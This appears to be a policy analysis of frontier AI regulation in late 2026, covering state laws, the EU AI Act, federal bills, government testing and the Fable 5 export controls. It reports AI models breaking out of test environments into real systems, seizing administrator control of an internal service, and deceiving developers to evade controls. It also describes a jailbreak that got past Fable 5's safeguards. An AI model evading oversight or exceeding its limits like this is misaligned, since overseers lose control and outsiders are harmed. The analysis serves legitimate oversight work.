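Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By then, OpenAI had begun releasing its o1 models, which reason before answering and do better when given more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. If a model's ability depends heavily on the computing power people use to run it, the amount used to train it is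 a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

Training computation is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed run from an earlier point, or try a technique that turns out not to help. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask which of these should count and point out that states could answer differently. Companies would have an incentive to count in ways that kept a model just below the threshold. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it does not mention failed runs or the computation used to generate training data.

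Their alternative would apply to any company that spent more than a set amount a year on AI research or on computing. It would regulate the company's overall conduct, including matters not specific to one model, such as protecting secret algorithms and watching for sabotage by insiders. The accidents of 2026 support this part of the argument. Measuring the models would not have revealed the faulty connection at a testing contractor or the alert that staff didn't escalate, both of which were organisational failures.

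California's law is a hybrid because its $500 million revenue test applies to the company. Revenue is a worse measure than the spending test Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. A well-funded laboratory could spend a billion dollars on research, sell nothing, and never have to write a framework. It would still have to publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents, but the state could not fine it under this law for failing to do so, because the civil penalties in both states apply only to *large* frontier developers.

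Both the American and European thresholds can miss later developers who reproduce a capability with less computation. Suppose the first model with a certain capability takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train, and the number needed halves every nine months, the historical rate for image recognition that Pilz and colleagues used. After 18 months, a follower needs only 10^26 operations and is no longer above the American threshold. Europe's threshold is a tenth as high, so the follower would stay above it for about four years. The true rate for language models may be quite different, but as long as the number of operations needed falls, a fixed threshold is more likely to cover the first developer to reach a capability than those who follow.

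A company-based rule also misses these later developers, because they are small. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this because they focus on new risks at the frontier. They also regard wide coverage as a fault, because it spreads a regulator's few experts over many companies and burdens firms that pose little danger. California's legislators acknowledged the gap in the opening findings of SB 53, which state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

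### Internal use and accidents in testing

California's and New York's rules also cover models that a company uses only internally. The framework must explain how the company manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of these risks. California's summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, and New York's go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

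The AI Act is weaker on internal use. Its duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. According to the Act's recitals, they do not apply to a company's own model used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Under the Code, signatories start evaluating a model during development. But a laboratory that used its strongest model only internally, to speed up its own research, could argue that the European duties had not yet begun.

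Incident reporting looks strict until one reads what counts as an incident. California and New York list four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that comes about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

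A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single event will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The known break-ins of 2026 caused no harm on that scale and no reported injuries, which rules out the first three and leaves deception as the only serious candidate. OpenAI's models got around restrictions, but a lawyer for the company could reply that they had exploited a technical flaw without deceiving anyone, or that the danger fell short of catastrophic. The law also excludes deception in an evaluation designed to bring it out. An official who wanted a report of the Hugging Face break-in would have had difficulty arguing that the law required one.

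The reporting deadlines also differ, though that matters less. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York gives them 72 hours, but the clock can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. On 5 July, OpenAI staff found that models had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. If New York's law had been in force and its definition had covered such events, OpenAI would have had to report this by 8 July, three days before the main break-in began. Neither deadline helps when the developer hasn't noticed an incident, and several of the 2026 break-ins went unnoticed for months.

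The Code of Practice has a broader list of reportable incidents, and its deadline for a first report depends on the harm. A signatory has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A breach need not physically hurt anyone to count, so the Code appears to cover a model that breaks into another company's database.

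Whether European law applies to model testing is in dispute. In October 2026, The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. It also reported that some lawyers thought a research exemption put such testing outside the law. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

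The lawyers' argument depends on Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but does not exempt "testing in real world conditions". A company can say that it was running a simulation and that its model reached real systems by accident. The Act's definition of real-world testing supports this defence because it covers trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, which the company did not mean to do.

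However, Article 55 obliges companies to assess risks that stem from a model's *development*, and it is hard to see what that covers if everything before release is exempt. The exemption also ends once a model is on the market. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the agent behind the Hugging Face break-in ran on two OpenAI models, one of them an advanced internal prototype. The companies have a reasonable case that prototypes are exempt, but a much weaker one for models they were already selling. If the Commission loses the argument over prototypes, it will have no authority over the most capable models during the months when their developers know least about them.

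The AI Kill Switch Act, an American bill that responded to the same break-in, has a similar gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The break-in started inside a test and involved an unreleased model, but according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing".

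### The bills before Congress

No federal statute yet requires a frontier developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities. The government relies on voluntary testing and on an accord that the heads of the leading companies signed with President Trump in September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were under consideration on 4 December. Each would set up a new regulator in the Department of Commerce, create a system of evaluations for the most advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

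| | FRONTIER Act (proposal) | MONITOR Act (proposal) | SAFE AI Act (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who would test | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators placed inside the companies |
| When | Through recurring reviews | Before release | Before internal or external deployment |
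| What would decide the outcome | The company's own risk plans, with no binding federal standards | Approval by the regulator | Safety standards set by the government |
| Who could stop a model | The government, if it found the model dangerous | The regulator, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary |

The FRONTIER Act is closest to the state laws. Developers would publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It began as a 269-page draft in June that provided for audits twice a year and penalties of up to $1 million a day. The version introduced in July would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed would face civil or criminal penalties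 (WLRN, 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*).

The June draft also defined incidents more usefully than the states do. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an event could count without any death, injury or loss of property. The draft's definition was broader in this respect, but it left a gap by excluding cases in which a model deceives its developer.

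For months, debate over this bill focused more on state law than on testing. The July version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, as FAI, an American think tank that supports the bill, acknowledged. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because it would have displaced so much state law. Trahan's revision would keep state laws that offer the public stronger protection. However, it lacks the clear bipartisan backing the bill previously had, because her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version.

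Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). It would introduce licensing, so a company could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it. Licensing is the strongest form of enforcement that Anderljung and colleagues considered in 2023. The developer would bear the burden of any delay, whereas the European Commission has to act against a model that is already in use.

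Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government staff would test models before the company used them internally, early enough to catch dangers that arise inside a laboratory. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders, so a break-in during a test could lead to a lawsuit even if it did not count as a reportable incident. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a minimum level of human oversight in AI research. Maloy, the one Republican sponsor, put the case modestly in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), saying that companies should be able to show that they have "done their homework" before wide use.

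Its main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models by four to eight months, so their developers could repeat two or three generations of advances before the first government evaluator started work.

It is uncertain whether the bills will pass. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and that some Republicans are sympathetic, but that Trump has resisted measures that might hold the industry back and has encouraged "self-policing".

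### Cost, rigidity and smaller firms

The state laws are far too light to drive the leading companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", which is what Trump has said strongly implemented regulation would do. A company can meet the duty to publish a transparency report by including the same information in the system card it was probably going to publish anyway. Large developers in New York must also share the running costs of the office that supervises them. California's maximum penalty per violation is about 0.2 per cent of annual sales for a company with just over $500 million in revenue, and negligible for the largest companies. European fines are more serious, since 3 per cent of a €10 billion turnover is €300 million.

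The proposals before Congress could cost far more, mostly through delay. A company waiting for a licence loses sales while its rivals abroad keep selling. Supporters can argue that a short wait is justified when a release cannot be undone, as with open weights. This argument is weaker for a model that runs on the company's own servers, because the company can withdraw or restrict it if something goes wrong.

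Critics also worry that laws will lock in today's understanding. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that trying to write perfect, fixed rules won't work. He prefers a market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. That might keep methods up to date, but developers would presumably choose and pay their own verifiers, and a verifier competing for customers has a reason to be lenient. Government licensing of verifiers, which the July version of the FRONTIER Act included, is meant to limit this. The laws in force also allow for modest updates. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, and the European Commission can adjust the EU's thresholds without new legislation.

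Many campaigners, by contrast, think the rules are too loose. In a letter to Senate leaders, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked for standards set by the government, "not AI companies", mandatory independent audits, and examination of models before both internal and external deployment. The signatories argued that when disclosure is voluntary, companies decide how much to reveal. Google's conduct illustrates this, since it said nothing about its three incidents until a newspaper asked.

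Legislators have mostly left smaller firms out. The $500 million threshold in California and New York spares start-ups the cost of a framework, and New York exempts universities doing academic research. This is a good reply to the charge that regulation entrenches the leaders, but it also means that the duties are lightest for the later developers who are likely to have the fewest staff to look for dangers. A law could cover small developers without imposing the full burden, for example by requiring them to run only a few tests for capabilities that others have already found.

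### Who else learns of the result

None of the three laws requires developers or officials to tell competing developers about a dangerous capability, so what competitors learn depends on what becomes public.

In Europe, a signatory of the Code gives the AI Office a report on each model. The signatory publishes a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Act requires the Commission to keep what it receives confidential, including trade secrets. Article 53 requires a developer to give businesses that build its model into their own products information about the model, including what it can and cannot do, but a rival training its own model is not entitled to the same information.

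California and New York require more public disclosure. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, which rival developers can read. The developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why.

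The duty to publish begins only at release. A developer that finds a dangerous capability and takes the most cautious course, keeping the model entirely in-house, need not publish anything that would warn other developers, though the state may receive its assessment in a confidential summary. The law counts making a model available to any third party for use as a release, so offering it to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would trigger the duty.

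Incident reports reach even fewer people. Officials in both states may share them with other government bodies, but both states exempt them from public-records requests. Other developers will see only anonymised, aggregated information in annual reports, which are due to start in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. If California reviews an incident just after one report comes out, the incident would not appear until the next report, nearly a year later. By then, an open-weight developer could well have matched the capabilities of the model involved.

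New York's new office may consider further reporting or publication requirements, and the law mentions plans and protocols for sharing information after a critical safety incident. The office could use this power to require that a warning about a faulty test environment go to every large developer, whose contacts it will already have on file. It would first have to address the narrow definition of such an incident.

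The federal bills would gather results at the new regulator in the Department of Commerce. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators who found a hazard at one company could check for it at others, and the regulator could update the standards for all companies to cover it. Developers would then benefit from one another's discoveries without hearing about them directly.

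## Testing by governments and outside evaluators before release

A developer that finds a dangerous capability in its own model may have to postpone a release, build new safeguards or turn customers away, while a competitor that searched less thoroughly keeps selling. This incentive can affect test results even if nobody falsifies anything, because the company decides how much to spend on elicitation, when to stop testing and how to interpret a borderline score. It can make each decision in good faith and still favor the answer that suits its business.

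An outside evaluator who tests many developers' models also has a better chance of noticing a recurring hazard than a single developer does. If a certain kind of misbehaviour appears in one in ten test programmes, a developer who runs one programme has a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. An evaluator who runs one for each of ten developers has a 65 per cent chance of seeing it at least once and a 26 per cent chance of seeing it at least twice, if the cases are independent. The second sighting is valuable because a single one looks like one company's bad luck. However, the evaluator's mistakes affect all ten developers, as Irregular's affected its clients in 2026.

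Sometimes an outsider's request for records is enough, as when Anthropic came across its January accident while assembling transcripts for METR.

### Executive Order 14409

The main American measure on outside testing is an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, two months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a testing scheme.

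The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and choose a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, consults other officials and then decides whether a model has reached the threshold, which would make it a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

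The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. This early release is meant to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

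Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer only two. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A company that uses a model only internally has no release to count back from. Section 3 also does not specify what officials may do if the tests go badly, and it expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

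The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that the government would be collecting sensitive model details in one place, which could attract attackers. The order provided no new money for the scheme.

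The agencies met their deadline. An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House had not released the unclassified framework by September. There was no sign of its publication by early December.

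### The American centre and the British institute

The government was testing models by agreement before the order. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By May 2026 it had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The companies also supply versions with reduced safeguards, and the new agreements allow testing in classified settings.

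Meta was not among the five. The earlier agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service points out that they did not require anyone to tell the public about the tests.

CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after Trump ordered federal agencies in late September to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". It leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, so it can examine dangers that the NSA's benchmark leaves out. It is also meant to be the industry's main point of contact in government and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. An agency with those duties might hesitate to announce that an American company's model is dangerous. But companies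 may be more willing to give a model without safeguards to CAISSI than to a regulator that could fine them.

Governments test models from developers outside these agreements only after release. CAISI assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 when anyone could already download it. Testing at that stage can't prevent the release, but it can still help network defenders, and it shows other developers what an open-weight model can now do.

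UK AISI has produced some of the most useful public comparisons because it tests several companies' models on the same cyber ranges. Outsiders can't get such a comparison from the companies' own ratings. AISI also tests safeguards, and was among the outside groups that tried to get around Fable 5's protections before its release in June.

In October 2026, AISI said that risks now emerge while a model is still in development. Its own accident in July had involved finished models, but one of the models responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype. An evaluator who gets a model 30 days before release may therefore be testing one that has already caused an accident. To find such risks in time, evaluators would need access during training, when companies are most protective of their work.

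### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days after signing an order that ruled out licensing for new models, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw one. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June in two versions. Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, was open to the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of Project Glasswing partners.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

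The Department of Commerce imposed the controls through a letter informing Anthropic that it needed an export licence. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the letter was based on a provision of the export regulations and on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

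The executive order did not bar the decision, because its clause against licensing limits only what section 3 authorises, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a congressional committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that no such review was required.

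The government acted on a report from Amazon, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes most fully. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and all eight models it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

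If that is right, the bypass was real but gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models and described the tasks, and no official has published evidence against the conclusion. The administration's complaint was partly about Anthropic's conduct. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls and damaged trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

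The dispute ended after 18 days. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

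The government can therefore take an American company's model off the market within hours without a licensing law. The same method would do little against an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* makes the related argument that export controls work only where there is a physical object to track.

The case also shows the limits of testing before release. American officials, UK AISI and several private groups had spent thousands of hours in total helping to test Fable 5's safeguards, yet Amazon's report of a jailbreak reached the government within three days of the launch. None of the testers had found a *universal* jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Amazon's was narrow, but the government had no agreed scale for judging how serious a bypass was.

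Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a way to score jailbreaks. It would rate each jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find the method. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work.

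### Objections to the American scheme

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while the government would still make the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI companies. But they rely on government funding, including from the Department of Defense, which the NSA is part of, so they might be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

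There is a reasonable case for keeping the test itself secret, because if the questions were public, developers could train their models on them and attackers would learn which abilities worry the government most. This does not explain why the White House has withheld an unclassified framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups has called for its publication, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview they gave to large companies. Open-source developers are among the most likely to reach the same capabilities later, and they cannot tell when their models have crossed the threshold if they don't know what it is.

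Access is voluntary, but supporters can point out that the leading companies take part. Their participation looks less voluntary after the Fable controls. At the administration's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default" (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). A company has a strong reason to accept a review if it knows the government can shut off its product, but this applies only to American companies that control access to their models.

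Officials with broad discretion can also use it against a company they dislike. In March, the Pentagon had moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a failed contract negotiation, and the company was suing over it when the export letter arrived. The government restricted Anthropic's models but left on sale others that could apparently do the same things. Officials may have been acting on a grudge, or they may have been responding hurriedly to a report about one product. The pressure on OpenAI later that month and the fairly quick settlement make a grudge less likely. Without public criteria, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and they won't be able to tell when another company is in the same position.

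In its June statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Published criteria would help companies that want to comply and those that suspect favouritism.

### METR and the OpenAI dismissals

Private evaluators fill some of the gaps between government tests. METR tests how well models can carry out long tasks on their own, including AI research. Companies have given it access to unreleased models, such as the early version of Mythos 5.2. METR has no legal power to demand anything, so what it learns depends on which models and records a company provides and how openly the company's staff answer questions.

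That dependence became a public issue on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* gives OpenAI's account and the researchers'. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

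The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have legitimate rules about what staff can send outside the company, and an employee assigned to brief an evaluator may break them in doing so. Outsiders can't judge whether the rules were reasonable or whether the researchers broke them. Either way, an employee who sees a colleague dismissed after contact with an evaluator will probably be more careful about what to tell one, and the evaluator can't know what was left out. A written agreement between a company and its evaluator, stating what staff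 may disclose and to whom, would protect both the employee and the company's secrets.

Outside evaluators gained political support around the same time. On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI and the president of OpenAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump that recommends four layers of control, including an external auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Eastland notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the administration had previously distrusted evaluators because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often worry about extinction from AI. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

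At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company would choose and pay its own auditor, so the auditors might be lenient, a concern that also applies to the private verifiers proposed in Congress.

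### Can an evaluator tell one developer about another's model?

Under the executive order, officials are to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". This could mean telling one developer what the NSA found in a competitor's model, or telling only the developer whose model it tested. The framework's promises of confidentiality and nondisclosure favour the narrower reading. Because the benchmark is classified, a Chinese laboratory would also certainly lack the security clearance to see the results, and a small laboratory might too.

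The order also creates a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The clearinghouse can notify a software company of a flaw in its program, which helps everyone who uses the program, but it was not designed to notify AI developers that models of a certain strength have learned to find such flaws.

Guidance published on 16 October goes further. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency), sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instructions from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that break through the limits set for it. An incident can qualify even if nobody outside the company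 is harmed, and the guidance also covers near misses. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that its models had taken control of an internal service. That would very probably qualify as a control incident, although it falls outside the narrower definitions in state law.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* recommends that companies, after making any reports the law requires, voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. It also recommends sharing lessons across the "value chain", which includes model developers, evaluation firms and infrastructure providers. For example, Anthropic would tell Irregular about a faulty test environment, and Irregular could tell its other clients, much as happened in July. But a competitor that trains its own model and uses a different testing firm could easily miss the warning.

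Two other efforts could reach more developers. NIST plans a community where organisations can share lessons from incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. CAISSI is seeking public comment until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things. Shared methods would let later developers run better tests without anyone revealing what testers found in a particular company's model.

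No public record shows an American agency or UK AISI passing one developer's unpublished finding about a dangerous capability to a competitor. Such a message would probably be confidential, so the lack of a record is weak evidence that none was sent. These bodies have published some of their work for any developer to read, including the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 and AISI's account of its own accident.

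In the Fable case, one company's finding reached the government, which responded with an order to a single developer. Anthropic then established that models from OpenAI and Moonshot could identify the same flaws, but neither Anthropic's account nor the press reports mention an official warning to either company. At least these two developers needed a warning if the capability was as dangerous as the government feared, though not if it was as ordinary as Anthropic maintained.

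## How a warning can reach other developers

When the 2026 break-ins came to light, developers had no agreed way of warning one another. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records, but only because OpenAI chose to publish it and Anthropic chose to act on it. A hazard notice is more dependable if the people involved have settled five things beforehand:

- the trigger, meaning the kind of finding that makes somebody send a notice;
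- the contents;
- the recipients;
- the deadline;
- the response expected from the recipients.

A notice can fail on any of these. In 2026, OpenAI had no rule that a worrying alert must lead to a warning, and Anthropic apparently did not warn AISI when it warned others in July.

### Telling competitors directly

The quickest warning is a call from an engineer at one company to a counterpart at another. Such calls become hard to organise as the number of developers grows. Twenty developers make 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2), and each pair needs a contact and some assurance of confidentiality. If each developer reports to a central body instead, twenty links are enough.

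*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) found that fear of leaking trade secrets and uncertainty about competition law had also discouraged companies from sharing test results with each other. American competition authorities said in 2014 that exchanging information about cyber threats would not usually raise legal problems. Sharing information about a dangerous capability is more delicate, because a company that tells a rival what its unreleased model can do is also describing a future product. The paper therefore suggests a limited exemption from competition law for specified kinds of safety information.

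In July 2026, Irregular unintentionally acted as a central body for its clients by warning four companies about the same issue. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the companies then made separate announcements, the last seven weeks after the first.

Irregular's private notice did not help developers who used other testing firms. They had to rely on the four companies' announcements and could easily have mistaken one fault for several. MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident* reports that Anthropic encouraged other AI companies to review their own tests as it had done.

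### The Frontier Model Forum

The main industry channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

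- flaws in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks;
- threats to models, such as attempts to steal or manipulate them;
- "capabilities of concern", including help with biological weapons, advanced cyberattacks and model autonomy.

The last category covers the discoveries that later developers most need to hear about. But sharing is voluntary, so the company that makes a discovery decides whether to share it. The Forum's 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, adds that recipients may use the information only for listed safety purposes, such as better tests, safeguards and incident plans. This gives a company some protection against rivals using its warning for product research.

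The Frontier Model Forum has described the results only in general terms. Its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had shared information of the kinds covered, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It does not mention any member warning the others of a newly discovered dangerous capability. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it when a member stays silent.

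Members of the Frontier Model Forum seem most willing to share information when they face a common commercial threat. *Frontier Model Forum*, a web article about choosing AI suppliers that cites Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to exchange methods of detecting Chinese companies that distil their models. If that is right, the leading companies were using the Forum to protect themselves against later developers, some of whom will also need warnings about hazards.

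The break-ins of 2026 were a good test of the agreement, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Forum. There is no public evidence that the Forum circulated a warning. It may have done so, because its exchanges are confidential, but the known warnings all came through other channels.

The agreement's wording may be part of the reason. It covers flaws in models, attacks on models and capabilities, and a badly configured network at a testing company is none of these. A model's readiness to attack real systems fits the categories better, but a company could reasonably disagree. Adding testing accidents as a fourth category would remove the doubt.

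Membership is a bigger limitation, since Z.ai and Moonshot do not belong to the Forum. The Forum announced in February that it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. Until it does, its warnings will mostly reach companies already at the frontier.

### What companies promise to tell one another

Companies' safety frameworks also include promises about sharing information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, including how firmly and specifically each company promised to share information with other companies and governments. On that criterion, Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90 per cent, Amazon 75, Google DeepMind 50 and OpenAI 10. Seven of the twelve scored 25 or less.

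Anthropic had promised to tell bodies such as AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum about potential capabilities of concern involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. G42 had promised to share "threat intelligence with industry partners". OpenAI's framework mentioned working with government and industry but did not specify what it would share.

The scores measure written commitments and did not closely match how companies behaved in 2026. OpenAI, which scored 10, announced the Hugging Face break-in a day after recognising it. Google, whose AI division scored 50, did not publicly mention its own incidents for weeks, though it may have told officials privately. The criterion also combines commitments to governments with commitments to competitors, so a company can score well without promising its competitors much.

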